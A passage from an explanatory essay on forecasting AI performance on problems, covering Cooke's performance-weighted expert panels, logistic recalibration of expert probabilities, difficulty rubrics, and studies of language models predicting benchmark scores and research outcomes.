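Another approach is to give better judges more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the best-known method. It works roughly like this:

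1. Experts answer test questions to which the organizers know the answers. For each, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.
2. The organizers score how well the experts' ranges match the true answers, and how narrow the ranges are.
3. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight. An expert whose ranges match the answers too badly gets no weight at all.
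4. They combine the experts' answers to the real questions using these weights.

With 20 test questions, about two of the true answers should fall outside a good expert's ranges. An expert whose ranges miss ten will probably have no influence on the result. For AI, a test question could be "How many of these 50 algebra problems did the model solve?", as long as nobody has published the answer.

Researchers disagree about how much weighting experts by their performance on test questions improves on a simple average. Using the same questions to set the weights and score the panel gives weighting an unfair advantage. In 2008, Robert Clemen scored panels on questions left out of the weighting and found no clear advantage over the simple average. Cooke objected that Clemen's way of leaving questions out was biased against weighting. In 2017, Cooke and Abigail Colson re-examined 33 studies with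 a different procedure and found that weighted panels usually did better than the simple average on the left-out questions.

A short test can't reliably distinguish stronger experts from weaker ones. If one expert is correct on 70% of yes-or-no questions and another on 60%, the weaker expert will match or beat the stronger one on about 40% of ten-question tests.

Wen and colleagues' study shows that picking the best judges after seeing their results can be misleading. For each of five topics, they took the researcher who had done best on that topic's pairs, and these five were right 60% of the time. But with only nine pairs per topic on average, the best of five people guessing at random would get about 69% right, so the 60% doesn't show that any of the researchers had real skill.

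No one seems to have tried these methods on judgments of which problems a model will solve. I would start with a simple average of the experts' judgments and add weights only after each expert has made about a hundred forecasts with known results.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Organizers can also leave the experts alone and correct their probabilities. If q is the expert's probability that the AI solves a problem, the corrected probability p comes from

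logit(p) = a + b × logit(q)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The experts first give probabilities for a sample of problems, and the AI attempts them. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the values of a and b that best fit the results. The organizers use these values to correct the experts' forecasts for problems that the AI hasn't attempted.

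Suppose a = 2 and b = 1. If an expert gives a probability of 20%, the odds are 0.25. Adding 2 to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The new odds are 1.85, which is a probability of 65%.

| Expert's probability | Corrected, a = 2 and b = 1 | Corrected, a = 2 and b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 63% |
| 20% | 65% | 79% |
| 50% | 88% | 88% |
| 80% | 97% | 94% |

The value of a corrects the level of the probabilities, and b corrects their spread. If an expert's probabilities are too extreme, b should be below 1. For an average of several experts' probabilities, b often needs to be above 1, because each expert knows something different and averaging pulls the result towards the middle.

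If b is positive, the correction keeps the problems in the same order, so it can't fix a bad ranking. For an expert who ranks problems badly, b will be close to zero, and every problem will get nearly the same predicted chance of being solved.

SciPredict's published figures allow a small test of this method on AI. If we treat the scientists' own success rates at each feasibility rating as forecasts for Claude Opus 4.5, a correction with values of about a = −0.5 and b = 0.4 fits the model's results well. It raises the forecast for the least feasible questions from 3% to 13% and lowers the forecast for the most feasible from 76% to 49%. The Brier score improves from 0.183 to 0.167, which is also better than the 0.178 from giving every question the same chance. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because we fitted and tested the correction on the same 405 questions, but the overstatement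 should be small because we fitted only two numbers.

The sample doesn't have to be large, but it has to include problems whose outcome is in doubt. If b is fixed at 1 and the sample has 100 problems that the AI has about an even chance of solving, the margin of error for a is about 0.4, so a true 50% chance could be estimated as anything from 40% to 60%. With 30 such problems, the range is 33% to 67%. A problem that the AI has a 97% chance of solving provides only about an eighth as much information as one with an even chance.

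The value of a goes out of date with each new model, because it measures the gap between the AI's real ability and the ability the expert had in mind. If the next model is 1.5 units stronger, a should rise from 2 to 3.5, and the expert's 20% should become 89% instead of 65%. But if experts have raised their own forecasts since the sample because of news about AI, the old correction will count the same progress twice, and the corrected forecasts will be too high.

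Organizers can avoid this by asking experts for an estimate that doesn't depend on the model, such as the chance that a typical colleague would solve the problem in a day. They can then re-estimate *a* for each new model from a fixed set of anchor problems, without asking the experts again. They would need to keep the anchor problems private and replace those that every new model solves.

The experts' ranking may stay accurate for longer. Reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol by a similar amount on the easy and the hard Dutch word puzzles, which is equivalent to changing only *a*. But a new tool can change the order of difficulty, as running code would in the Spelling Bee, and adjusting *a* can't account for that.

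### Rating what a problem demands

Judges who rate "difficulty" have to combine many things into one number, such as how much knowledge a problem needs, how long the reasoning is and how easy the answer is to guess. With rubrics, they rate each of these separately. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics, with levels from 0 to 5 or more, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. A story problem about a character's false belief might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

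Some of the rubrics cover things that experts easily overlook. One measures how unusual an item is, because a model may have seen common ones in training. Another measures volume, because a question with ten simple sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, even though it needs no more mathematical skill. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess, which distinguishes multiple-choice questions from open ones.

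Five people rated a sample of items with the rubrics and reached a consensus using the Delphi method. GPT-4o's ratings of the same items correlated with that consensus at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the rubric. GPT-4o then rated all 16,108 items, which came from 20 benchmarks and were far too many for specialists to rate.

The next step was to run 15 models on the items and train a simple program for each model to predict its successes from the ratings. One way to score a program is to measure how often it gives an item the model solved a higher chance of success than one it didn't. Guessing gets 50%. On average, the programs got 84% on the kinds of task they had trained on, 81% on new kinds of task and 75% on new benchmarks. On the same measure, the SciPredict scientists' feasibility ratings get about 64% for Claude Opus 4.5. The SciPredict questions were all of one kind, which makes them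 harder to tell apart, so the comparison favors the rubrics.

The rubrics improved calibration more than ranking. A language model that Zhou and colleagues had trained on the text of the questions ranked new tasks almost as well as the programs that used the rubrics, scoring 79%. But its probabilities were off by 7.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for those programs, according to *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum. Training one of the programs took four seconds on a laptop processor, whereas training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

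Each rubric also gives the model an ability score that doesn't depend on which other models were tested. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, so it had an even chance of solving items at that level when their other demands were no higher. In principle, a forecaster can compare these scores with the demands of a new problem before anyone runs the model on it.

The newest models in the study date from late 2024 and early 2025, and the scales were already too low for the strongest of them, which solved a fair share of the items at the top level. The programs' predictions for reasoning models also got noticeably worse on new benchmarks. Mathematicians would need higher levels to tell research problems apart. They might also have to apply the rubrics themselves, since GPT-4o is unlikely to rate the demands of an open problem accurately. Zhou and colleagues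 didn't test whether specialists' ratings predict AI's successes better than GPT-4o's do.

### Letting AI make the judgment

A model that can apply a rubric might also be able to replace the expert. Researchers have started to try this for exam questions, for example in *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (Kolesnikova, Fedyanin et al., 2026). Models may seem even better placed to judge what is hard for models, but that is an assumption.

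Models' own difficulty ratings seem to predict their accuracy only weakly. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, asked 38 models to rate the difficulty of 60 graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The correlation between a model's ratings and its own accuracy was only −0.185 (negative because harder problems should have fewer right answers). Models were right 67% of the time on the quarter of problems they rated easiest, 68% on the next quarter, 59% on the third and 38% on the hardest. They could pick out the hardest problems but could hardly distinguish the rest. The correlation pools models with different abilities and rating habits, so it may be stronger for some individual models.

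The models' ratings also failed to rise when problems became harder for them. When Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage to each problem, the models' accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, but they rated these versions as slightly easier, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Models do better at forecasting average scores on whole benchmarks. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) described published tests without giving their names or results, then asked for the score a model had achieved. Six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in language models or machine learning, made 20 predictions each.

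| Forecaster | Average error, in points | Correlation with real scores |
|---|---|---|
| The average score for every test | 21.7 | none |
| Seven specialists | 19.6 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 13.6 | 0.69 |

The specialists improved on the simple average by only two points, while GPT-5 improved on it by eight. Memory probably doesn't explain GPT-5's lead, because it did about as well on 79 results it predicted as soon as the papers appeared. Its confidence was also somewhat informative about its accuracy, with an average error of 9.9 points on its most confident forecasts.

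However, most of these scores belonged to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were already old, so GPT-5 could have learned a lot about their abilities from earlier papers. No such papers exist for next year's model, and human experts have made their largest errors when forecasting future models. With an average error of 14 points, a forecaster also can't tell whether a new benchmark will be slightly too easy or about right.

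Wen and colleagues built a system to predict the results of AI research. It combined GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 older pairs of ideas, with a program that searched for related papers. On the 45 pairs that specialists also judged, the system was right 64.4% of the time and the specialists 48.9%. That is a difference of seven pairs, and the system's true accuracy on pairs like these could be anywhere from 50% to 77%. Its 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is better evidence. Each of those pairs included an idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. On unpublished ideas, the system's accuracy was 63.6%.

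The training made most of the difference. Without it, GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of pairs, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That description understates the model's performance a little, because they showed each pair in both orders and counted the model as wrong if its answer changed with the order, so random guessing would have scored 25%. Still, training on the outcomes of thousands of earlier comparisons raised the model's score by 25 percentage points. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that even small models can match or beat the leading ones at this task after similar training, though it covered only language research and did not establish whether researchers who used the forecasts would choose better projects.

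The human specialists had spent years reading papers and running experiments, but they had no comparable training on pairs with the answers provided. That kind of practice might improve their judgments a lot, or as little as it did for Bejar's test developers. At nine minutes a pair, a specialist would need about 900 hours to work through the 6,000 examples.
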